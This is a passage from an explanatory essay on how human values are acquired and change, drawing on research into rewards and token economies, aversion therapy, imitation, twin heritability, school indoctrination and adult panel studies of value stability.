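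The same meta-analysis found that praise increased interest on both measures. This is encouraging for Anna's parents, who gave her no prizes, although Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that praise did less for children than for college students. We also can't assume that findings about drawing apply to generosity. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that nearly all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and pictures. A child who loses interest in felt-tip pens has not given up a value, so these experiments can't establish whether paying a child to tell the truth would make her care less about honesty.

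### When token economies end

In a token economy, people earn tokens or points for behaving as the staff want and exchange them for rewards. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran an early one on a psychiatric ward and reported in 1965 that patients did useful work for as long as it earned tokens. The tokens did not give the patients a lasting reason to work, since they worked much less when the researchers ended the arrangement and worked more again as soon as it was restored.

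In *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976) tested whether a token economy could leave people less interested in the rewarded activity than before. They gave 44 children aged about nine to eleven a daily choice of four maths games and recorded for 13 school days how long each child spent on each game. The children then earned credit towards their school's maths awards for every three hours they spent on certain games. One group earned credit for their two favourite games, another for their two least favourite, and a third for two they picked themselves. A comparison group earned credit for all four. After about two and a half weeks the experimenter ended the credits, saying that they had been unfair to other classes, but left the games in the room for another 13 school days.

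The table below gives the average number of minutes a day spent on the credited games. The last column gives the time comparison children spent on matching games after the credits stopped.

| Games that earned credit | Before | During | After | Comparison children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child's two favourites | 19.3 | 25.6 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Two games the child picked | 14.5 | 21.9 | 6.8 | 16.1 |
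| The child's two least favourite | 6.7 | 22.4 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

Children played more with the credited games while the credits lasted. Once the credits stopped, children spent much less time than the comparison group on games they had picked or had liked least. Disappointment at losing a reward can't fully explain this, because the comparison children lost one too. Boredom is also unlikely, since the children who had played most with the credited games did not tend to play with them less afterwards.

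But the pattern doesn't fit the overjustification theory very well. The theory predicts that rewards most reduce interest in activities people already enjoy, yet the children who earned credit for their favourites ended up no different from the comparison group. Greene and colleagues point out that the comparison children's own preferences evened out over time, which makes both results hard to interpret. By the end, each comparison included only eight or nine pairs of children. The total time spent on the four games did not differ reliably between groups or phases. The children had moved to other maths games, and the credits had not put them off maths.

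Many token economies are for people who rarely do the rewarded behaviour, so they have little interest in it for a reward to undermine. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which, on average, rewards neither raised nor lowered later engagement. For them, it is more likely that the behaviour will stop when the tokens stop, as Ayllon and Azrin saw.

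### Aversion therapy

Aversion therapy is a form of counterconditioning. Mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, some doctors and psychologists tried to make gay men heterosexual by showing them pictures of men while giving them electric shocks or drugs that made them sick. Sexual orientation is not a value, but this was one of the most determined attempts to remove something central to a person's life by conditioning.

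Some practitioners claimed to have changed their patients' sexual orientation, but their evidence was poor. Few of the studies had an adequate comparison group, and patients had strong reasons to say they had changed, because many lived in countries where sex between men was a crime and psychiatrists classed homosexuality as an illness. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research on attempts to change sexual orientation and concluded that lasting change was uncommon. Participants still felt attracted to their own sex, and researchers could not verify any significant increase in attraction to the other sex. Some participants showed less physical arousal to all sexual material.

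The task force also found reports of depression, anxiety, suicidal feelings and loss of sexual feeling among people who had gone through aversive treatment, and many patients dropped out. Most of the early studies were not designed to detect harm, so we can't tell from them how common it was. They give no reason to think any benefit made up for the harm.

This failure doesn't prove that conditioning can never change what people deeply want. Orientation may be unusually hard to change because conditioning did not produce it. *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses* says that particular sexual cues can gain their appeal by association. A person's response to such a cue might change while his orientation stayed the same. But the reduced arousal shows that an apparent success can be misleading. A therapist who measured only whether a man still responded to pictures of men might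 have counted him as cured when he had lost sexual feeling altogether. Someone who punished Anna for giving could make the same mistake, because she might stop giving, and feel sick at the thought of it, without coming to believe that she should keep her money.

### Behaviour, liking and value

If Anna gave only when somebody might find out, her giving would depend on continuing reward, like the patients' work on the ward. She might instead feel warmly about generosity all her life, even after her parents stopped praising her, but keep her money whenever giving meant a sacrifice. Her liking for generosity would then have outlasted its reward, as the preference for a brand did. To hold generosity as a value, she would also have to act on it when that required a sacrifice, and in situations where nobody had ever rewarded her for it.

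Extinction alone can't show whether Anna has the value or only a habit or a liking. Either of those may also persist without reward. Under the learning rule, even something she wanted for itself would lose its value if nothing good ever followed, so fading would not prove that she never had the value. The devaluation experiments that Rigoli relies on don't answer the question either, because they did not test whether rats would keep working for a cue for years.

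Her generosity may have lasted because her secret gifts do bring a reward. She may be pleased to think of the person she has helped, or proud of herself. If that satisfaction is worth 6 to her, the value of giving will fall from 10 towards 6 but no lower, however long she goes without praise. Alternatively, she may keep giving because she believes she owes help to people in need, in which case the end of the praise gives her no reason to stop.

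Pride is an incomplete explanation, though, because Anna can be proud of having been generous only if she already thinks generosity is admirable. A child whose family admired thrift might instead have grown up to feel proud of saving the money.

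## How far upbringing determines values

Anna could have come to admire generosity without anyone praising her for it. Her parents may have given money away in front of her, or explained why people should. Children learn by watching and listening as well as by being rewarded, so parents might shape their children's values without conditioning them. But children also inherit their parents' genes, which makes it hard to tell how much of any resemblance comes from upbringing.

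### Copying what people do

Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross found in 1961 that children copy adults even when nobody rewards the adult or the child. They studied 72 nursery-school children. A third of them watched an adult kick a large inflatable doll and hit it with a mallet, a third watched an adult play quietly, and the rest watched nobody. Each child then went to another room with a similar doll among the toys. Many of the children who had seen the attack repeated the adult's particular blows and phrases, which the other children rarely did.

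In a later study by the same researchers, children saw a film in which someone attacked the doll and was then either rewarded or punished. Compared with children who saw no film, those who saw the attacker rewarded were more likely to attack the doll, and those who saw the attacker punished were less likely to. Rigoli argues that the children already liked rewards and disliked punishments, and that the film probably taught them only which to expect for attacking the doll.

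A child who hits a doll because an adult did has copied an act. If Anna volunteers at a food bank as her parents did, she may have copied them in the same way. To have adopted their value of helping others, she would also have to help people in ways she never saw from her parents.

### Adopting what people want

Rigoli proposes that people can copy other people's goals as well as their actions, a process he calls imitative incentive learning. A child works out what someone else is trying to get and begins to want it herself. Unlike in conditioning, nobody has to pair the thing with a reward. If Rigoli is right, Anna could have come to value generosity just by seeing that her parents cared about it.

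Much imitation has simpler explanations. People copy each other's expressions and postures automatically, without wanting anything. They also imitate others to get closer to them, as when a child takes up a friend's game for the friend's company. Rigoli thinks neither explanation fits Bandura's first experiment well, because the children attacked the doll after the adult had left. But the children may have enjoyed hitting the doll, or concluded from the adult's behaviour that this was allowed.

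Most of the experiments that might support the proposal are also ambiguous. In one that Rigoli describes, people who had read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more eagerly, but only if they already cared about it. The story seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had. In another, participants made choices on a partner's behalf, learned what the partner preferred, and then made choices for themselves that were more like the partner's. The partner's approval may have worked as a reward. In a third, participants saw someone choose one of two images that could win money and became more inclined to choose it too, perhaps only because they concluded that it paid better.

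The best evidence comes from an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing to earn them. When they next did a task for discs, their performance improved. They could never exchange the discs for anything, so Rigoli concludes that they wanted the discs for their own sake.

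However, a child who sees adults handing out discs may suppose that the discs are useful, or may want one so as not to be left out. A devaluation test could help here too, by checking whether children still work for the discs after learning that they are useless and that the other children have lost interest in them. Rigoli says researchers don't yet know whether an end adopted in this way fades unless the child keeps seeing others pursue it, or whether children adopt ends more readily from people who resemble them.

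Parents also tell their children what to care about. Rigoli doubts that instruction is a separate way of acquiring ends, because a child may do as she is told to win approval, or may infer from the instruction what her parents want and come to want it too. He knows of no experiment showing that people come to want something for itself because someone told them to pursue it.

### Perceiving a value and accepting it

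The psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that a child takes on a parent's value in two steps. First she has to perceive correctly what the parent values, which is easier if the parent expresses it clearly, often and in words she understands. Then she has to accept it, which is more likely if she thinks the parent is being fair, feels close to the parent, and feels that the value is her own choice.

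Discipline that helps a child understand a parent's values can also make the child less willing to accept them. A father who shouts at his daughter for lying makes it obvious that he cares about honesty, but he may also make her resent him and reject what he says. Grusec and Goodnow therefore doubted that any one kind of discipline, such as reasoning with a child, always works best.

Either step could have failed in Anna's case. At four, she might have thought her parents praised her for sharing because they wanted a quiet house. She would then have learned to avoid quarrels, and might have given her toys away only to children who made a fuss. At fifteen, she might have understood that her parents valued generosity but decided that other people were exploiting them.

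### How similar parents and children are

In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) asked 399 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven, and their parents, about eight of Schwartz's values. Each question described a person, such as someone who always wants to help those around them, and respondents said how similar they were to that person.

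If the correlation were 1, a parent's score would predict the child's exactly, and if it were 0, the parent's score would not help predict the child's. The correlations between parents and children ranged from −0.02, for fathers' and sons' benevolence, to 0.23, for fathers' and sons' self-direction, the importance of thinking and choosing for oneself. The average across the eight values was about 0.12. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.12 means that a child whose mother is above average on a value has about a 54 per cent chance of being above average too. The mothers and fathers resembled each other slightly more than they resembled their children, with an average correlation of about 0.16.

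Measurement error makes these correlations too low, but correcting for it would raise the average only to about 0.17. The researchers also left out questions about tradition and universalism to shorten the questionnaire for the children, and families may pass on some things more reliably than the values they measured. M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed American high-school seniors and their parents in 1965. They found a correlation of 0.47 between parents' and children's party preferences, but much weaker correlations on most political issues.

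A low correlation between parents' and children's values doesn't necessarily mean that parents failed to teach what they wanted to. Kandler and colleagues cite evidence that parents distinguish between the values they hold and the values they want their children to hold. A mother who cares a lot about power may try to raise a kind and modest son. If she succeeds, she will have influenced his values, but a study comparing his values with hers will show a difference.

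### What twins can add

When children resemble their parents, the reason could be upbringing or genes. Twin studies try to separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version, researchers divide the variation in a value into three parts: A for genes, C for the environment that twins share, and E for everything else that makes twins differ, including measurement error.

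Suppose that identical twins correlate 0.50 in how important they find tradition, and fraternal twins 0.30. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

A + C = 0.50

½A + C = 0.30

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.20, so A = 0.40. C is then 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and E is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Researchers would say that tradition is 40 per cent heritable in this group. *ACE in the Hole* gives the general formulas, where rMZ is the correlation for identical twins and rDZ the correlation for fraternal twins:

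A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

The formulas sometimes give impossible answers. In Kandler and colleagues' study, identical twins correlated 0.50 in benevolence and fraternal twins of the same sex 0.17, so A would be 0.66 and C would be −0.16. Such a result could come from chance or from genes that have an effect only in combination, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few of them.

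Kandler and colleagues used a more elaborate model that included the parents' answers, so they could estimate how much parents' values affect children's apart from genes. Averaged over the eight values, genes accounted for 26 per cent of the variation between children, and the direct influence of parents' values for about 1 per cent. Other experiences that twins share accounted for 7 per cent, and the remaining 65 per cent came from experiences they don't share and measurement error. After correction for measurement error, the genetic share rose to 37 per cent and unshared experiences made up about half. The results varied a good deal between values, with an uncorrected genetic share of 47 per cent for achievement but no genetic influence found for security.

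Other twin studies broadly agree. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Shared environment generally had a weaker effect, and unshared environment had some effect on every value. The wide range of heritability estimates suggests that no single figure applies to values in general. Even studies of children of similar ages can disagree. *Values in Middle Childhood* found no genetic influence on how open seven-year-olds were to change, whereas Kandler and colleagues attributed 41 per cent of the variation in a similar measure to genes.

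Political attitudes seem to develop differently. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), Hatemi, Funk and colleagues followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence before early adulthood, while the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Among people in their early twenties who had left home, however, genes had a sizeable influence, which remained stable through adult life.

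So if Anna shared her parents' politics at seventeen, it may have been because she lived with them. Once she moved out, she could choose her own friends and newspapers, and her temperament could affect those choices. The comparison has a weakness, though, because the adults and the children were different people who grew up at different times, and their politics might have developed differently for that reason.

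### Doubts about the twin method

The formulas assume that the experiences that affect the trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. This is open to doubt, because identical twins often share more friends and people may treat them more alike. Suppose such experiences raise the correlation between identical twins in the tradition example from 0.40 to 0.50. The correct heritability would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 20 per cent, but the formula would give 40 per cent.

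*Twin Studies of Political Behavior* raised this kind of objection to the claim that genes significantly influence political ideology. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) then used new data to test whether environment alone could explain why twins have similar politics, and found little support for that explanation. Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues (2019) still consider some of the twin method's assumptions easy to violate. Like Kandler and colleagues, they included other members of the twins' families. We can reasonably conclude that genes affect values to some extent, but we should not rely on the exact percentages.

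### Heritable values can still change

Heritability describes differences within a group, so a heritability of 40 per cent does not mean that genes fix 40 per cent of a person's generosity and leave 60 per cent to upbringing. Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, define it as the genetic variance of a trait divided by its total variance in a population, and warn that people confuse this with another biological meaning of the word.

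For example, suppose that genes contribute 4 units of variance to generosity in some country and environment contributes 6. Heritability is 4 / (4 + 6) = 40 per cent. If families and schools then start to treat children more alike, and the environmental variance falls to 1, heritability rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 80 per cent, although the genetic variance has not changed. *Inheriting our politics, part 1* (Hecker, 2012) gives the real example of height. As rich countries reduced malnutrition and disease, more of the remaining variation in height came from genes, even though better food had made people there taller.

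A change that affects everyone equally doesn't alter heritability. If a new school programme raised every child's generosity by two points, the differences between children would stay the same, and so would the correlations between twins. Twin studies therefore can't show how far a whole population's values could change. In Kandler and colleagues' study, parents and children both rated power lowest and put benevolence at or near the top. The researchers suggest that socialization could produce this common order even if it has little effect on differences between families.

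The genetic share may include some effects of upbringing. If Anna was born with a warm temperament, her parents may have found it easy to praise her, and the praise may have made her more generous. An identical twin would have attracted similar praise, so a twin study would count the effect of the praise as genetic. In *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, Fuentes and Bird (2022) therefore regard heritability as only a correlation, not a measure of nature against nurture or even of how much variation genes cause.

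The unshared environment can also include what parents do. If two sisters hear the same lecture about honesty and only one of them takes it to heart, her parents have influenced her values, but the model counts this as unshared environment because it makes the sisters differ. So the very small parental share in Kandler and colleagues' results means that parents' own values do little to make their children alike, but it does not mean that upbringing has no effect.

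### Heritability and shard theory

Shard theory holds that rewards build up a person's values over a lifetime. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* that this treats people as nearly blank slates. He reasoned that if values came from each person's history of rewards, genetic differences should not explain so much of the variation in values between people.

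Shard theorists replied that their theory is about how genes influence values, not how much. A discussion under *The heritability of human values* uses the fear of death to make a similar point. Genes could dispose people to fear death, but they would probably have to do it indirectly, with the help of learning, because they can't contain a ready-made idea of death. Similarly, nobody is born knowing algebra, but some people may inherit a talent for mathematics.

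Genes might, for instance, set how rewarding a child finds approval. Suppose approval is worth 10 to Anna and 4 to a classmate, and their parents praise both equally for sharing. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2, sharing is worth 8.9 to Anna and 3.6 to the classmate after ten rounds of praise. If all the children in a group received the same praise and differed only in this inherited sensitivity, their liking for sharing would be 100 per cent heritable. Yet it would also be entirely learned, since none of them would have acquired it without the praise.

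In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes, whose account of valence was described earlier, says he thinks both that people's genes go a long way towards predicting their personalities and that people acquire their goals and preferences by reinforcement learning during their lives. A comment on it adds that genes can shape personality without acting on the brain's rewards. For example, someone who inherits a small, weak body has more to fear from aggressive people, and may become more anxious through experience.

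This reply succeeds against the argument from heritability, but it also makes shard theory compatible with almost any estimate of heritability. To support the theory, researchers would need to identify the inherited differences in reward and show that they lead to different values through learning.

The small effect of the shared environment is a more serious difficulty. Parents provide many of a young child's rewards, so if rewards build values, we might expect siblings raised together to resemble each other more than their genes explain. On most values, they do so only slightly. A shard theorist could answer that parents reward siblings differently, or that friends' approval soon matters more than parents'. Both answers are plausible, but if either is right, it would be harder for parents to instil a particular value on purpose.

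### Schools that tried to change what pupils believed

Governments have sometimes tried to shape the values of a whole generation. Twin studies would not detect the effect of a new curriculum that reached every child, so researchers have to compare children who were taught it with children who were not.

In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a change in China's school textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new textbooks that the government intended to shape pupils' political views. Provinces adopted them in different years, each starting with the pupils who entered senior high school that year, so pupils one year ahead still studied the old books. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students from all over the country at Peking University.

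Opinions might have been changing anyway, so the researchers compared older and younger students both in provinces that had switched books and in provinces that had not yet done so. Suppose, using invented figures, that trust in officials rises from 5.0 to 5.6 between two year groups in a province that switched, and from 5.0 to 5.2 in one that didn't. The estimated effect of the books is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

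Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more likely to see China as democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, all as the government had wanted. But the reform did not clearly change their attitudes towards the environment or ethnic minorities, although the government had wanted it to. The evidence on whether the students behaved differently was mixed.

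The textbooks succeeded mostly in changing beliefs about how China is governed and how markets work. A student can learn from a textbook that officials are trustworthy without coming to care about anything new. Protecting the environment is closer to a value, because it requires people to give up something else they want, and the textbooks made no clear difference there. The students had done unusually well in exams, so they may have absorbed textbooks more thoroughly than most people their age.

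Nazi Germany went much further, and researchers could still measure the effects when people who grew up under it were old. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2015) compared people born at different times, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Those who grew up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed anti-Semites, meaning that they gave extreme answers to several questions about Jews. People born in the 1920s and 1930s also had a much more negative opinion of Jews on average.

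Age alone can't explain this, because people born before that period were less anti-Semitic too. But school lessons can't be assumed to account for the whole difference. The same children met anti-Semitism in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and in films, and many lived through bombing and defeat. Even in these age groups, committed anti-Semites were a minority, so years of indoctrination did not produce the same result in everyone.

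Anti-Semitism rose most among children who grew up in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Grusec and Goodnow's second step offers one explanation, since a child may more readily accept what a teacher says if her parents and neighbours already agree.

Hostility to Jews is an attitude towards a group of people, not a value in Schwartz's sense, and we can't tell from the surveys whether Nazi schooling also changed how much people cared about obedience or kindness. But the attitude lasted. People who had attended Nazi schools still differed from Germans born after the war when surveyed in 2006, at least 61 years after that schooling ended.

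## How much values change in adult life

What people learn when they are young can last, as the effects of Nazi schooling did, but people might also acquire new values or lose old ones as adults. Someone who is stingy at twenty might become generous by forty.

### Early settling or lifelong openness

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people change their views easily in their late teens and early twenties, and much less easily afterwards. According to the increasing-persistence hypothesis, people's views become a little harder to change with every decade. A third possibility is that people stay open to change all their lives and change their views whenever their circumstances change.

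Researchers can test these ideas with panel studies, in which they question the same people years apart. If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, people in their early twenties should change their answers a lot, while people of 35 and 65 should both change them little. If resistance to change keeps growing with age, the 65-year-olds should change less than the 35-year-olds. If people stay open to change throughout life, those who have been through similar events should change by similar amounts, whatever their age.

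In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Krosnick and Alwin used three sets of repeated interviews with American voters, from 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980, to separate real changes in political attitudes from random error in people's answers. The youngest adults changed most, and resistance to change did not keep increasing after early adulthood. The impressionable-years hypothesis predicts this pattern. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to error.

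In 1998 Penny Visser and Krosnick reported that both young and old adults were easier to persuade than the middle-aged. This is consistent with the earlier result, because old adults may be easy to persuade but rarely meet anyone who tries. Young adults often leave home, start work and make new friends within a few years, so they may change more only because more happens to them.

*Opening "Openness to Change"* tested this with Watergate, the scandal that made President Nixon resign in 1974. Americans of all ages were exposed to the news, but the young were more sensitive to it. However, Anat Bardi and colleagues found in *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) that the more life-changing events people had been through, the more their values changed, and that age was only a marginal predictor. Youth may matter more for political attitudes, which Watergate changed, than for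 the values Bardi's team measured.

### The Bennington women

The most famous evidence for early settling comes from Bennington College in Vermont, then a women's college. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied its students from 1935 to 1939, when most of them came from wealthy, conservative families and most of their teachers were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, but only about 15 per cent of students in their last two years did. Newcomb also followed individual students through college and found that many became more liberal.

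Newcomb and his colleagues questioned many of the same women again around 1960, and he did so again with Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen in 1984, when most were in their sixties. The women were still unusually liberal. They preferred the Democrat Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan by nearly three to one that year, while most American women of their age and education preferred Reagan.

These women changed in early adulthood and then stayed much the same for almost fifty years, but this doesn't prove they could no longer change. Newcomb found that those who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends. They had chosen these people partly for their politics, and their company then gave them little reason to reconsider. Anna could keep her values the same way, by making friends who admire generosity.

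The women were also a small and privileged group, and the researchers asked mainly about politics. Someone can switch parties without changing her values if she comes to believe the other party will do more for what she already cares about.

### Keeping one's place while everyone moves

"Stable" has two meanings in this research. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their position relative to one another, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average. Suppose four people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6 at the age of 30, and we imagine two ways they might answer at 50:

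| Person | At 30 | At 50, case A | At 50, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| David | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In case A, everyone now cares more about tradition, but the correlation between the two sets of answers is 1 because their order hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at correlations would miss this change. In case B, Anna and David have changed places and the correlation is −0.8, but the average is the same, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the change.

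People can keep roughly the same rank relative to one another on a value while the group's average changes. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people, aged 20 to 28 at the start, for eight years (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). The rank-order correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Over the full period, the group as a whole came to care more about conservation (tradition, conformity and security), self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) and power.

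### Telling change from error

People also give different answers when nothing about them has changed. Anna may hesitate between "important" and "very important", misread a question, or have just come from a family quarrel. Part of the variation in answers is therefore error, and the rest, called the reliability of the measure, reflects real differences between people. If the reliability is the same on both occasions and the errors are unrelated, then:

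observed correlation = reliability × true correlation

With a reliability of 0.6, answers given at two different times would correlate only 0.6 even if nobody's values had changed. Someone who took that correlation at face value would think that people's rank order had changed a good deal.

One way to separate error from change is to compare short intervals with long ones. Error lowers the correlation by the same amount however far apart the surveys are, while real change accumulates. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) studied 1,599 Dutch people who answered questions about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between one survey and the next was 0.53, and the correlation between the first and the last was 0.44. If all the change between surveys had been real, lasting and independent of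 earlier change, the correlation over the whole period would have been the product of the correlations for the six intervals, or about 0.02, and the 2008 answers would barely have predicted the 2020 answers.

We can use these figures for a rough estimate of how much people really changed. Assume that reliability is constant and that real change accumulates steadily. The surveys were two years apart on average, so if s is the true correlation over one year:

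reliability × s² = 0.533

reliability × s¹² = 0.441

Dividing the second line by the first gives s¹⁰ = 0.83, so s is about 0.98 and the reliability is about 0.55. The true correlation over 12 years is therefore 0.441 / 0.55, or about 0.8. On these assumptions, people kept their rank relative to one another far better than the raw correlation of 0.44 suggests, though not perfectly.

### Whether changed answers last

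Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, approached the problem by asking whether people who change an answer stick to the new one. Suppose someone rates her agreement with a statement as 2 in one survey and 4 in the next. If she has really changed her mind, the best prediction for the third survey is 4. If she has a settled opinion and her answers only fluctuate around it, the best prediction is the average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight to give each earlier answer:

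expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If φ is 0.5, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and there is no sign of lasting change. The closer φ is to 1, the more the prediction depends on the second answer rather than the first. β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

They applied this to 183 questions and scales about opinions and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. They found no evidence of lasting change for about 40 per cent of these items. For most of the others, φ was only a little above 0.5.

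One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were only fluctuations, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

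That subtraction probably gives too low a figure. Suppose x people really changed their minds and all kept the new answer, while half of the other 257 − x repeated it by chance. Then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. This is still a small share, but if a random 1.6 per cent changed their minds every two years, about 28 per cent would do so at least once in forty years. But this question showed more lasting change than three-quarters of the others.

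Age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the questions. For most of these, people aged 30 or younger made more lasting changes, and on general political views all the evidence of lasting change came from them. But older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think about seriously until their own parents are old.

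Some opinions also changed among people of all ages. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when politicians were changing their positions and the subject was often in the news. Changes in churchgoing and party membership were more likely to last than changes in private opinions, perhaps because someone who joins a church makes friends there who expect to see her next week. Views on whether children should obey or think for themselves were among the few private opinions that showed lasting change. That question is close to the conflict between conformity and self-direction in Schwartz's circle.

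An important limitation of the method is that φ does not show change that everyone shares. If everyone had moved one point in the same direction, as in case A, the constant α would have absorbed the change. Four years is also a short time to look for slow change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years, and allowed for the possibility that each person drifted steadily in one direction. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report that steady drift was the best fit for 297 of Lersch's 428 questions and a settled opinion was the best fit for 112.

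Lersch therefore seemed to have refuted the earlier conclusion, but the changes were small. The average person moved 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that pace, a person would move 0.28 in forty years, much less than the typical difference between two people of the same age. Edelmann and colleagues reached a similar result with 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. Answers to most questions showed some change within individuals, but this change usually explained little of the difference between people. American college graduates changed less than people without degrees, the opposite of what we would expect if college made people permanently open to new ideas.

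### Studies of Schwartz's values

Most of those questions were about attitudes and behaviour. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) reviewed 19 publications, covering 25 samples, that followed adults' values on Schwartz's model. It found moderate to high rank-order stability and small changes. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and also found high stability, except in women's conservation values, which were most stable at about 50 and less stable afterwards.

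Teenagers' values seem to be less stable than young adults'. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) followed 465 high-school students from 15 to 18 and found three-year correlations of 0.30 to 0.56, compared with 0.69 over four years among Vecchione's young adults. Some of the gap may be due to measurement error, because the researchers divided the circle into 19 narrow values, and narrow values are usually scored from fewer questions.

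In the Dutch data, young adults also changed most. Leijen and colleagues found an average correlation over 12 years of 0.34 for people born between 1980 and 1992, and 0.47 for those born between 1946 and 1964. The importance the younger group placed on stimulation, meaning an exciting life, fell by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with about a fifth of a point in the older group. The younger group also came to care less about power and more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security. However, it included only 106 people.

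The same data show why researchers need to follow individuals instead of comparing young people with old. Older Dutch people cared much less about pleasure and comfort than younger ones did, but no generation's interest in them changed over the 12 years. The generations differed from the start, perhaps because the younger ones grew up in a richer country. Comparing age groups alone could have led us to conclude wrongly that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

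Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who had answered in 2008. People who keep filling in questionnaires for 12 years may also have unusually stable values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, therefore used 10,860 people from the same surveys, most of whom had answered only some of them. They too found that values keep changing after 25, and that younger adults change more. Universalism became more important throughout adult life. Men's and women's values already differed considerably by 25 and changed at similar rates afterwards.

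*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports on two longer German studies, one that followed highly educated peace activists for 18 years and one that followed a sample of the general population for 26. In both, people's values kept changing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. People gradually cared less about power and achievement and more about others and stability.

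These trends could have causes other than age. Between 2008 and 2020, Dutch people lived through a financial crisis and several terrorist attacks elsewhere in Europe, which might have made them care more about security even if they had not grown older. Most of these studies also measure each value relative to the person's average rating of all values, so one score can rise only if another falls. If Anna came to care more about everything by the same amount, her scores would not change.

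Together, the studies support a weak form of the impressionable-years hypothesis. Young people's values change most, but the change slows gradually and does not stop at 25 or 30. Personality traits such as conscientiousness follow a similar course. *Personality stability and change*, which combined studies of 178,503 people, found that the rank-order stability of traits rises through early life and levels off in young adulthood.

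### Migration, work and parenthood

If adults' values mostly stay the same because their lives do, a large enough upheaval, such as moving to another country, should change them. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned people of Finnish descent in Russia before they moved to Finland, and again afterwards. After the move, the migrants cared more about universalism and security, and less about power and achievement. But about two years after the move, their values had moved partway back to where they started. A study that ended after the first year would have overestimated how much migration changes people's values in the long run.

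Occupations raise a different problem, because people choose them. Police officers may value security because the job taught them to, or they may have joined because they already valued it. In 2014 Bardi and colleagues published three studies of people entering a new way of life: police recruits in training, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three, people's values already suited their new surroundings near the beginning. The researchers found clearer signs of later change among the migrants, whose lives had changed more. So if a charity's staff are more generous than a bank's, we can't conclude that working for a charity makes people generous.

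Parenthood appears to affect women's and men's values differently. In 2018 Lönnqvist and colleagues reported that new mothers came to care more about conservation values, but found no such shift among new fathers. A baby may make safety and routine seem more important, but mothers' daily lives also tend to change more than fathers', so the difference may be due to who looks after the baby.

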